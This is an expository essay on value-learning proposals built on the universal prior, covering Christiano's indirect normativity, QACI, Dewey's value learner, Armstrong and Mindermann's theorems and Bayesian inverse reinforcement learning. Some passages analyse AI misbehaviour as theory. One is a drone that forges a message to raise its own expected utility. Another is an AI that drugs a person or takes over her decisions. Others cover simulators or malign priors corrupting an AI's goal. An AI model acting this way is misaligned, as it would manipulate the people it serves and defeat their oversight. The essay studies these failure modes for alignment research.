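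U is a single number, unlike an ordinary utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. The AI can influence U because the person at the terminal has enough computing power to simulate the AI and see what it does. Suppose she would enter 0.9 if the simulated AI cured diseases and 0.2 if it built itself a palace. An AI that understands this can reason that U will be 0.9 if it cures diseases, so it cures them. This reasoning requires a decision theory such as UDT, which treats an agent's choice as determining every mathematical fact that depends on that choice. Christiano hoped that this setup would let the person control the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different kind of agent.

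Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, also by Christiano, offers a simpler definition for the same purpose. It defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. He then suggests applying the definition to actions instead of worlds, so that the designer can leave the reflecting person to decide how to assign probabilities to worlds and how to calculate the effects of an action. Christiano argues that, in the meantime, an AI that is unsure what that person would conclude will act sensibly given its uncertainty.

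### Where the universal prior enters

The universal prior enters at the definition of H. Write d for the whole record of stimuli and responses, s for a new stimulus and r for a possible response. Each candidate model is a program p that takes stimuli and returns responses. The probability that the defined person gives response r to s is then

P(r | s, d) = W(r) / W,

where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs that reproduce the record, and W(r) is the same sum over those that also answer s with r. Choosing only the simplest model amounts to keeping the largest term. A defender of the proposal, commenting under *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, described this second form: give an AI a long string of bits that a human produced, and have it find the most likely program behind the string under the universal prior. The result would work much like an upload, a program that reproduces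 a particular person's thinking.

Without the weights, H has no definite value outside the record. If a program fits the record, it still fits after we add the exception "if the stimulus is s, answer r; otherwise continue as before", for any s outside the record and any r. The record therefore rules out no answer to any new question, and every question that matters is new, because the recorded person never used a computer with unlimited power.

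These exceptions lengthen the program, which reduces its weight under the prior. If s is a 1,000-bit question with no shorter description, the exception adds at least about 1,000 bits and divides the program's weight by roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An exception such as "answer differently after the first thousand hours" might add only 30 bits, but that still divides the weight by about a billion. The prior therefore strongly favors treating the person at the terminal as a continuation of the person in the laboratory, provided that a model of the person is the shortest program to begin with.

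The prior also determines how much data the researchers need. Suppose that a generic model of a human is a million bits shorter than a model of this woman, and that the specific model gives each of her responses twice the probability that the generic one does. The generic model starts out 2^1,000,000 times as probable, and each response halves that ratio, so the two models become equally probable after a million responses. At one response every ten seconds, that would take about 116 days without sleep. Neuroimaging is attractive because a scanner might supply a million informative measurements far sooner.

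A different prior could replace the universal prior. Neuroscientists might write down a general model of a brain with adjustable connections and assign prior weights to the settings of those connections, so that the class contains only brains. *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* summarises the idea as taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a favourable environment and adopting whatever values it settles on, without mentioning how to obtain the emulation. The universal prior substitutes for neuroscience that nobody has yet, because it lets a designer define a model of a brain without knowing how brains work.

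### The hazards of 2011

A machine-written abstract of *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) lists several problems with specifying a human by the shortest program that produces the recorded data.

If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of the person's behaviour may consist mostly of that description, and the researchers will have learned nothing about the person alone. As in Steiner's comparison, a program that generates a universe and points to the person is far shorter than a model that stores one bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

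This would not matter if the researchers wanted only to predict her, but it can defeat Christiano's purpose, because H has to respond to stimuli that she never received. The recorded stimuli already occur inside the simulated laboratory, so a program that simulates the universe can reproduce all her responses while ignoring its input. When the definition connects T's screen to that input, the program ignores the screen as well and continues to print whatever she did after the recording session. The final number would then depend on unrelated events, such as what she had for lunch. The commenter who described the search for the most likely program recognised the general problem of separating the human from the rest of the world, but expected clever tricks to solve it.

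Simulators are the other main hazard. An agent with far greater resources could simulate the recording session and work out what the person will say. If it can also alter her surroundings, it can control the results without her noticing. According to the abstract, an agent may also realise that others are trying to specify its behaviour and may shape its output accordingly. These are early forms of the malign-prior argument that Christiano made in 2016, but here the corruption affects the goal itself. If simulators control the shortest program that fits the record, H by definition gives the answers they choose. A more intelligent AI would not discover a mistake, because it would be correctly maximising U as the designer defined it.

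Changing the measure of complexity, or using a more specific model of computation, might repair this. The abstract gives no details, but a limit on memory illustrates the idea. Suppose the definition admits only programs that use no more memory than a detailed brain model requires. A program that stores the state of a whole planet or simulates a civilisation in full would exceed the limit, so the search would have to select something closer to the size of a person. But a limit set too low would exclude the person, and one high enough to include her would also admit some other mind that imitates her. A memory limit also does not address an agent outside the recording that tampers with the laboratory. According to the abstract, such modifications may solve individual problems, but the problems do not appear readily solvable in general.

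Christiano later lost interest in this part of the proposal. In *What is paul-boxing?* he says that other approaches have mostly superseded the modelling of a boxed person, which Bostrom called the "crypt", and that it was never really necessary. He gives more importance to the other idea, working out a person's values by asking what she would do in a favourable environment. He also recommends describing the goal indirectly, as doing whatever people want, and having the AI ask them when the time comes.

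### Objections to the deliberation

Even a perfect H might give a bad U. One reader suggested to Christiano that a person shut in a box for a lifetime to work on a single moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make herself a very pleasant environment and then create a community to work with. Its members could be copies of herself, emulations of other people or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. He admitted that her values might still change. For example, she would soon realise that her situation was hypothetical, and he thought that this would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

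Other commenters thought the remedy created new problems. A person with complete control of their environment would have endless ways to procrastinate, and small early choices could greatly affect the final answer. One person may not be able to build a productive society of emulations while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. A decent person might refuse to search through simulated Earths because some would contain terrible suffering. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that a "reasonably intelligent human" is intelligent enough for the scheme, given that a village fool would fail. Christiano argues in *Indirect decision theory* that the standard is lower than it seems when the person judges actions. She needs to foresee a consequence only if the AI can foresee that she would care about it, so her reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI.

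If the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, she may never enter a number. Christiano suggested stopping programs after, say, a million years, but he also wanted her to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations, which no fixed limit permits. One commenter proposed giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever halt. No real computer can do this for every program, but T can because it exists only as a definition. The instruction would make U harder for the AI to reason about.

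Another objection, apparently from the forum writer and cryptographer Wei Dai, is that if a person's true values are largely selfish, the simulated people will eventually notice this and direct the AI to benefit them instead of the biological humans outside. He saw the same difficulty for other indirect definitions of value, because a phrase such as "my own welfare" refers to the copy when a copy uses it. This problem doesn't depend on the universal prior, since even a flawless emulation of a selfish person would have it.

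Mitchell Porter, in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objected to the whole strategy because Christiano had formalised how to hand the work to simulated researchers but had left every detail of the extrapolation unspecified. The plan assumes one immensely powerful procedure that makes a causal model of a researcher and another that gets the model to solve the problem. Porter wanted people to explain scientifically how humans make decisions, idealise that process by its own standards and then build the result into an AI. He suggested thinking first about how to do this for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, by finding its utility function or decision procedure, deciding how to combine the utilities of many worms, and then making the AI. The defender replied that he would welcome progress on that direct problem, but that the only approach available so far was to the indirect one. Porter's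 route would avoid a search over all programs but would require a scientific theory of human decision-making.

### What the AI has to know about U

Several objections concern the difference between defining U and knowing anything about it. Some readers assumed that the AI would have to run the person's deliberation, which would take an absurd amount of computing power. The reply was that it only has to reason about the probable result, much as people make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow. One commenter feared that an AI might in practice decide it had to run the calculation and consume the universe in the attempt. Wei Dai apparently thought it more likely that an AI with realistic computing power would never learn enough about U to do anything.

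He supported this with a thought experiment. Christiano had argued that an AI that can carry out any human reasoning will know to avoid whatever humans suspect is bad according to U, such as torture. But suppose the designers supply only a cryptographic hash of the neuroimaging data, a short string computed from the data that nobody can feasibly reverse, and add to the definition of H a search for the data that match it. If the hash is long enough, U is exactly the same number as before. People who know the recorded woman still expect U to be low if the AI tortures anyone, but an AI that cannot break the hash can't derive this from the definition. The AI may therefore be unable to use a definition even if it is precise.

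Christiano apparently answered that the AI could notice that humans predict one another well, and then adopt their models or simply ask them. The critic doubted this because an AI needs a usable model of a human before it can reason as humans do, and he did not see what it could ask about torture when nobody can formalise the word. The evidence on this point now favours the proposal, since language models trained on human text discuss torture fluently without anyone having formalised it. It is still uncertain whether such a model would connect what it knows about people to a formal definition built on brain scans.

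Learning about U by watching people also involves the AI's own beliefs, and Christiano expected the prior to be used a second time here. He called this the "sketchy part" of the plan, because the AI would look at the world and draw mathematical conclusions from the assumption that a universal distribution had generated it. He thought the AI would need something like this assumption even to understand how to build infrastructure, but he worried that the assumption might lead it to conclude that it was in a simulation whose owner had perverse motives. He expected a properly formulated UDT to avoid this problem. He therefore already held a version of the later claim in 2012, though his reason for it concerned acting in the world, not defining the person.

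One reader suggested that the AI ask the hypothetical person which universal distribution to use. Another commenter agreed that she should be able to correct such assumptions, but pointed out that the AI needs some working principles at the start because it cannot estimate what she would recommend without already having beliefs.

Apparently, Wei Dai also worried that the AI might use its influence over mathematical facts to make the hypothetical person choose a definition that is easy to satisfy. The answer was that the people in the deliberation should accept no input from the AI and should not simulate it until they understand how to do so safely, just as they must avoid building a dangerous AI. Wei Dai accepted this and also suggested seeing the scheme as a trade. The AI improves the human world, and in return the simulated people, who care about that world, give the AI the high number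 it is trying to get.

Such trades can turn into threats. In a discussion of a later post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, one participant warned that a distant agent could take control of an AI through blackmail if its designers had not prepared for this. He thought the danger applied to any AI that reasons about logical consequences of its choices, whether or not it gets its values indirectly.

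### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a 2022 proposal whose main proponent is Tamsin Leake, keeps the hypothetical deliberation but does not try to extract a person from the world. In 2023, Leake and Persson gave a fuller mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and they believed most critical details were in place.

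The procedure starts with a real event in which someone receives a question as a computer file, works on it for a set period and saves the answer as another file. The formal goal locates both files as data in a mathematically described world. It is then defined using what the answer file would have contained after the same interval if the question had been different. If the original question was about chess, the replacement might be about what an AI should do with its power. The answer to one question can become part of the next, so the deliberation can continue well beyond a single interval.

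QACI uses simplicity weights in two places. The designer does not know which mathematical world is the real one, so the definition considers many candidate worlds and gives more weight to simpler ones. It also needs a rule for finding the files within each world. A file on a disk is a pattern of magnetisation or electric charge, and a contrived enough decoding rule could find any file in any object. QACI therefore favours simple rules for locating the data and for replacing them with other data. Both sets of weights depend on description length, as the universal prior does. In a reply to a reader, Leake and Persson agree that their treatment of similar pasts resembles a dot product of distributions over world states, a sum that is large when two states give weight to the same things. The definition needs some such comparison to tie the altered history to the real one, because otherwise the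 counterfactual answer could come from an unrelated world.

The 2011 hazard of finding the universe instead of the person mostly disappears here, because QACI is meant to find the universe. It simulates the person together with her room and changes the file on her desk, so she has a chance to read the new question. The simulators remain a problem, because a simple world might contain a civilisation that reproduces the question file in a place with a shorter description than the real one, and the definition would then take its answers from that civilisation. A long file of random bits makes accidental matches very unlikely, but it does not prevent deliberate copying by someone who can simulate the original.

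### Making chosen strings more probable

Christiano posted his 2012 proposal on LessWrong at the request of the forum user cousin_it, who also suggested a more direct use of the universal prior. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* starts from the problem that designers do not know the true physics and could hardly detect a human, or even a paperclip, in the history of an arbitrary program. But they can say which strings of bits they like, and ask a UDT agent to make those strings more probable under the universal prior.

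An agent's actions can affect the universal prior, even though the prior is a fixed mathematical object, because it sums over all programs, including those that generate a world containing the agent. Suppose that a world has a 300-bit description and that specifying any location in it takes another 50 bits. If a string appears at one location, the program that reads it there contributes 2⁻³⁵⁰ to the string's probability. If the agent copies the string to a million locations, a million such programs together contribute about 2⁻³³⁰.

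In cousin_it's example, the string describes the shape of a paperclip, and the agent covers the planet until it looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. A designer could also balance paperclips and staples by having the agent minimise the difference between the probabilities of two strings. One commenter objected that a description of the particles in a computer's memory looks nothing like the string the memory holds. Another replied that a fairly short program converts one into the other. The first doubted this, because the instructions for finding and reading the memory might be longer than the universe's description and the string combined.

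The proposal doesn't recover anyone's utility function. The designer still has to choose the strings, and cousin_it warned that well-meaning people might pick patterns of brain activity that correspond to happiness and lose many other human values. The proposal does show that the universal prior can be part of a utility function as well as a means of inferring one.

### What each prior covers and what its removal would cost

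The 2012 proposal places its prior over models of the person. It doesn't need a prior over utility functions, because U follows from H and T once both are defined. The prior includes all programs and weights them by length, so the original version meets both conditions for resembling the universal prior. A version with a memory limit fails the first condition because it excludes some programs. QACI assigns weights to hypotheses about the world and to rules for locating data in it, and it models the person as part of that world. Both proposals illustrate Christiano's claim well, and both allow simulated agents to influence how the goal is defined.

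A designer with a working brain emulation could write it into the definition as H, without using any weights. Simulators would then have no way to replace the person, though they might still mislead the AI about the world. However, any errors in the emulation would become a permanent part of the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises this concern about any mathematical model of a brain, citing the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong. Christiano is less worried about the fragility of minds. He argues that if a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions, observations can quickly rule it out, which makes a person easier to specify. But this only works if there are alternative models to choose from, which a single handwritten emulation doesn't provide.

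## Putting the universal prior on the utility function itself

Christiano's 2012 definition puts the universal prior on models of a person, and the utility function follows from what that person would conclude. A more direct approach treats utility functions as the hypotheses. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each candidate utility function in a pool and acts on the weighted average. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Dewey argued against simple reinforcement learning for learning values, because an agent that maximises a reward can drift away from the values the reward was meant to represent.

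### Dewey's value learner

The agent's history is the sequence of everything it has done and observed. For each possible action a, the agent calculates

V(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

and takes the action with the highest V. The outer sum runs over the complete histories h that could follow the action, and the inner sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool. P(h | past, a) is a forecast of events. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given everything in h, including events that have not happened yet. The agent therefore scores each future by the opinion about values that it would hold at the end of that future.

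*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that brings someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 1/2 to each destination, a correct delivery has a utility of 1, a wrong one has a utility of 0, and sending the customer a question reduces utility by 0.1. Flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.9, because the drone will know where to go after either answer, so it asks without having to be programmed to.

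The same formula can favour tampering. Suppose the rule for P(U | h) treats any message that reads "home" as proof that the customer wants the sandwich at home, and the drone can send itself such a message without losing any utility. The drone then calculates that it will get 1 instead of 0.9, even if the customer is at work. A better rule would give no weight to a message that the drone wrote. If the probabilities come from Bayes' rule, and the drone's actions don't affect what the customer wants, then the drone's expected future probability for each destination equals its present one, whatever it does. It can still learn where the customer wants the sandwich, but it cannot expect to shift the probabilities towards a destination it chooses. Dewey's formula allows such a rule but does not specify one.

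Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that Dewey gave only a general framework, with no technical details of how to achieve safety. To use the formula, a designer must choose a pool of utility functions, a prior over them, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation if a particular utility function is the right one. The formula works equally well whether the pool contains two functions or every computable one.

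### What a utility function takes as input

In a 2022 forum discussion, one participant said that a prior over utility functions is easy to describe abstractly, since one can use the Solomonoff prior over programs. Another was sceptical and asked what inputs and outputs such a function has, and how anyone would compute the likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the same observation under two hypotheses. When the colleague at the drinks machine ordered coffee in a good café, the ratio was 95% to 5%, or 19 to 1.

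*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) largely answers the question about inputs. It extends AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, from rewards to general utility functions. These functions take a whole history of actions and observations and return a non-negative number. The main condition is continuity, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.

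Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a discontinuous utility function with no optimal policy. An agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and 0 if it never takes it. Acting at step 2 is worth 0.5 and acting at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0, so no policy is optimal. The function is discontinuous because the history in which the agent waits forever is worth 0, while histories that match it for arbitrarily many steps are worth almost 1. They prove that an optimal policy does exist when the utility function is continuous.

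A further difficulty is that some programs in the universal prior print observations for a while and then stop. A designer can treat this as the agent's death and assign a utility to the shortened history, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next and have the agent assume the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action either gives a reward of 2 or ends the interaction, each with probability 1/2. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the end is death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the end is ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it to playing safe.

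In this theory, a designer supplies the agent's utility function, so the agent doesn't learn it. The weights of 2 to the minus description length apply only to environments. The utility function takes the agent's own history of actions and observations as input. That history may contain pictures of the colleague enjoying her tea, but it doesn't contain the enjoyment, so a carelessly chosen function could give high utility to the pictures alone.

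### Sezener's likelihood

A program in the ordinary universal prior prints a string, and one wrong bit eliminates it. But a program that returns utilities does not predict what a camera will record, so observations cannot count for or against it until someone adds a model of how a person with those utilities would behave.

Can Eren Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, filled this gap by modelling the person as a reward maximiser and using Solomonoff's prior to find likely reward functions. He offered this as a general framework for estimating a human's values from behaviour, since he considered those values far too complex to formalise easily by hand. In schematic form, the weight of a reward function R after the AI has watched someone is proportional to

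2^(−K(R)) × P(behaviour | R)

where K(R) is the description length of R. If two reward functions predict the same behaviour, as a lasting taste for tea and one that ends next January both do this year, the prior favours the one with the shorter description.

Potapov and Rodionov had suggested something similar two years earlier. Their version of AIXI divides its model of the world into other agents, each with its own program and history, and everything else. They expected this division to give shorter descriptions of any world that contains agents, and called the preference for it an "ethical bias". The AI would then adopt the values it found in the other agents. To simplify their first analysis, they assumed that those agents are themselves AIXI-like maximisers with perfect value systems, though they acknowledged that real agents differ in their resources and assumptions. Their experiment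 tested only whether a simple learning agent would keep the values it had acquired from a temporary "social" reward after that reward stopped, not whether it could infer values from behaviour.

Both proposals depend heavily on the maximiser assumption, under which every lapse counts as a preference. Suppose that the colleague wants to give up sugar but takes a lump whenever the bowl is next to the machine. A maximiser never acts against her own wishes, so the AI must conclude that she wants sugar exactly when the bowl is within reach.

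### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems

An AI might instead learn how rational the person is from the same data, using simplicity to choose among combinations of values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The person's policy π specifies what she does in every situation, and a pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π and the environment perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

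Suppose the colleague picks tea in every situation. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What she picks | What an AI maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | Tea 1, other drinks 0 | Tea | Bring her tea |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | Tea −1, other drinks 0 | Tea | Keep tea away from her |
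| Takes tea out of habit, whatever the rewards | Every drink 0 | Tea | Nothing in particular |

Treating the tea drinker as rational seems sensible in this small example, but over a whole life the same construction gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, which implies that nobody has ever made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs degenerate. A reasonable pair, by contrast, would match human judgements about when people act irrationally.

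Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because p can ignore the reward function and always return π. With a suitable planner, the colleague's behaviour is therefore compatible with her loving tea, hating it or wanting something unrelated to tea.

An AI that guesses wrongly can do a lot of damage. A policy's regret is the highest total reward possible minus the total the policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1 and the AI makes a single choice between bringing tea and bringing coffee. If coffee earns 1 and tea earns −1, an AI that always brings tea has a regret of 2, the largest possible,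 and one that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1.

A preference for simple hypotheses usually removes results of this type, but it does not here. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so a description of any compatible pair becomes a description of the policy once a short instruction is added. No compatible pair can therefore have a much shorter description than the policy. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs in the table, so each of them is within some small number of bits, c, of the shortest compatible pair.

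A similar argument applies to a reasonable pair. If we replace R with its negative and p with a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the description length changes by at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann write that complexity "fails to distinguish between a reasonable human reward function and its negative".

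These results require a reasonable programming language, defined as one that can express the constructions briefly. In a language designed for the purpose, the reasonable pair could have the two-bit code 00 and every other pair could have a very long code. This is the problem of the reference machine again, but more data will not reduce its effect, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

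Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Penalising running time counts against a planner that searches for the best action, because it has to run the policy once for each available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code can recognise the policy inside and run it only once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs then remain close to the minimum. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the person of habit, whose reward function is trivial, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the perfect maximiser. Requiring the two to be about equally complex doesn't rule out degenerate pairs either, because a pair can meet that requirement by using habit in some situations and maximisation in others.

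### Whether the reasonable pair is longer

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer. They argue that a reasonable pair contains a huge amount of information about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a complete account would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone also doesn't determine what counts as a bias. American and Indian subjects explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

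Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, replied that Occam's razor may be enough. He compared the problem to physics, where scientists explain the history of the world with laws and initial conditions. Degenerate explanations also fit that history, such as a "law" that outputs the recorded history without using the initial conditions. If the argument against Occam's razor worked for preferences, he thought, it would probably work for physics too. He also found the arguments for the conjecture weak, because they did not show that the simplest way to predict a person does without planners and rewards.

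One respondent accepted the parallel, saying that prediction doesn't require a division into parts for either people or physics. He said the division matters for counterfactuals, such as what the world would do from a different starting state, and that a search guided only by simplicity and accuracy probably wouldn't find laws that support them. If it did, he would take this as a sign that physics really works by simple laws that don't depend on the initial state. But he would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads really drove their behaviour.

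He also argued that many decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, so the chance that the correct one is the simplest is close to zero. Kokotajlo objected that similar complexity is not equal complexity. Adding a small twist to a good theory produces another of similar length, but a search for the simplest theory will not choose the twisted version. If it did, Occam's razor would fail everywhere. The respondent saw the appeal of this argument for physics with unlimited data but thought it clearly false for preferences. Kokotajlo replied that intuitions are not arguments. He agreed that Occam's razor is probably insufficient, and disputed only whether Armstrong and Mindermann had shown it.

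Kokotajlo's distinction matters because a small difference in description length can make a large difference in weight. Suppose the shortest description of the colleague's policy is a sensible planner applied to a sensible reward function, and takes a million bits. If converting it into a habit adds 40 bits, the sensible pair outweighs the habit by about a trillion to one. But suppose a model of her neurons describes the same policy in 900,000 bits without mentioning rewards. The habit then takes 900,040 bits and outweighs the sensible pair by a factor of 2^99,960. The dispute therefore depends on whether the most compact description of a human being includes wanting and planning, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

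The reversed pair is a problem even in the first case. The reasonable pair might be a few bits shorter than its negative in a language whose basic operation is to maximise, but engineers often write their problems as minimisation, and in a language built on that convention the negative could be shorter. The choice between serving someone and thwarting her should not depend on which convention the language uses.

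### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

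One of their appendices describes a poker hand. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. If she folds, she may have overestimated that risk, or she may want Bob to have the money. An observer who assumes that poker players usually want to win will choose the first explanation. The assumption is short and most people would accept it, but Alice's fold does not imply it.

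Asking Alice what she wants does not settle the matter by itself, because her answers are also part of her policy. The same degenerate pairs explain both her words and her bets, unless the AI assumes that people usually describe their aims honestly. One forum commenter expected to recover utility functions by dividing behaviour into rational and irrational parts, and observed that people who notice a bias in themselves usually say that they did something stupid, rather than that they no longer know what they want. Treating such remarks as evidence of what people want requires the same assumption of honesty. Even with that assumption, people's statements are unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

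A more recent proposal, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an AI can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if someone keeps her promises because she cares about trust, an AI could infer that she also cares about discretion, even if it has never seen her keep a secret. According to the paper, the widespread use of simple utility functions has obscured this possibility. Such structure could shorten the description of a reasonable pair, but it would shorten the description of the policy, and therefore of the degenerate pairs, by nearly as much. The structure helps an AI choose among pairs only if the AI assumes that values have it.

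An AI with no such assumption could keep every compatible pair and average over them, as Dewey's agent does. Another appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann shows why this is risky when the AI can change the person. Suppose the AI assigns 99% probability to her ordinary reward function and 1% to a "twisted" one, under which she wants whatever she pursues after the AI has altered her. Leaving her alone is worth 0.6 under both. The AI could instead give her a drug that makes her pursue some easily satisfied goal, which is worth 0.599 under her ordinary reward function and 1 under the twisted one. The drug's average value is about 0.603, so the AI gives it to her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if she is not already fully rational, the AI gains by taking over her decisions even without the twisted function, since it can make her pursue her ordinary rewards more effectively.

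### Hard to avoid, but not enough

A designer who wants to include every possible utility function will have trouble avoiding something like the universal prior, because an infinite set of functions needs unequal weights. Those weights do not identify what a person wants, but this does not refute Christiano's claim, since he said only that such a prior plays a role.

The second conclusion, however, weakens the case for the claim. If a proposal needs normative assumptions anyway, those assumptions might narrow the candidates so far that description length no longer matters. If we assume that people choose nearly rationally from a fixed list of outcomes, for example, inferring their utility function is an ordinary statistical problem. Practical inverse reinforcement learning works this way. But a loose assumption, such as "people usually want what they say they want", leaves an unlimited number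 of reward functions that agree on everything the person has said and disagree elsewhere, so the AI still needs a general way to weight them.

A designer can also drop the utility function and keep the universal prior. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) rejects reward maximisation as the foundation of agency but keeps a Solomonoff mixture over programs that generate complete histories of actions and observations. His agent treats its own actions as interventions and updates its beliefs only on how the world responds.

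### The three questions applied

The proposals differ in what they put a prior on. Dewey's formula uses one distribution over histories and another over utility functions but specifies neither, so the pool of utility functions could be five handwritten ones or an infinite set. Sezener puts Solomonoff's prior on reward functions and fixes in advance how the person makes decisions. Wyeth and Hutter put a universal prior on environments and none on utility functions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider simplicity weights on the planner and the reward function together, which comes closest to an AI that assumes nothing about people.

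Sezener's proposal therefore closely resembles the universal prior, while Dewey's does so only if the designer chooses an infinite pool and weights it by length. If a finite list replaced the universal prior, the true utility function might have no weight. But even the universal prior doesn't guarantee that the AI will find that function.

A finite list would also close one route by which simulated agents could influence the AI. Under the universal prior, a program that returns rewards could contain a civilisation that chooses them. The program would fit the evidence as long as its rewards made the person's observed choices look sensible, and the civilisation could freely set the rewards for unobserved choices. As in Kosoy's muman example, later observations might never reveal this. Whether such a program could be short enough to matter is as uncertain as the other estimates of this kind.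 Even with a handwritten list, simulated agents could still influence the AI through its forecasts of what the person will do.

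## Choosing the possible utility functions by hand: inverse reinforcement learning

In practice, designers often choose the candidate utility functions by hand. Researchers who build inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) systems usually start from a description of one task and consider only rewards they can express in its terms, which for driving might include speed and the distance to other cars. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the AI only has to find the weights. Such a system contains no list of programs, so if it recovers a utility function and counts as credible, it is a counterexample to Christiano's claim.

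### The update rule

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the set of all reward functions for which the observed behaviour is optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, so the authors needed a way to choose from it. One of their methods penalises the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty simplifies the reward function by making it zero in all but a few situations.

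In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best guess with a probability for every reward function. They assume that a person in situation s takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ(s, b)), summed over the available actions b.

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward under R the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The number α measures how reliably she picks the better action. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always choosing the best one. This model of choice, known as Boltzmann rationality, gives the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

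Suppose an AI considers two reward functions for the colleague at the drinks machine. Under the first, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and under the second the values are reversed. With α = 1, she chooses tea with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, under the first and about 0.27 under the second. Each choice of tea therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward function by e, about 2.72. If the AI starts from even odds and sees her choose tea three times, the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95. If the designer had set α to 3, one choice of tea would have been enough to reach 0.95.

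In this calculation, the designer chose even odds as the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several other priors for different tasks. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing about the rewards, and a prior concentrated near zero suits a task where most situations hardly matter. For an adventure game in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, they use a prior that relates the rewards of similar situations, since whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has picked up the treasure. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method, whose penalty on large rewards acts as a prior, is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under one of these priors, provided that the expert behaves optimally and the AI knows the expert's whole policy.

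Their experiments used randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations and simulated agents that behaved well but not perfectly. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's method, even though it used a uniform prior and the true rewards were drawn from a bell curve. Inference can therefore still be accurate when the prior has the wrong shape.

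### Confidence when every hypothesis is false

A missing hypothesis is more serious, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. Suppose that the colleague has no preference and chooses tea or coffee at random, with equal probability. Neither reward function describes her, yet in about 98 out of 100 records of 10,000 cups, the AI ends up more than 98% sure of one of them. This happens because the odds depend on the number of teas minus the number of coffees. A difference of only four cups gives odds of 55 to 1, and over 10,000 cups the difference is typically about 100 in one direction or the other.

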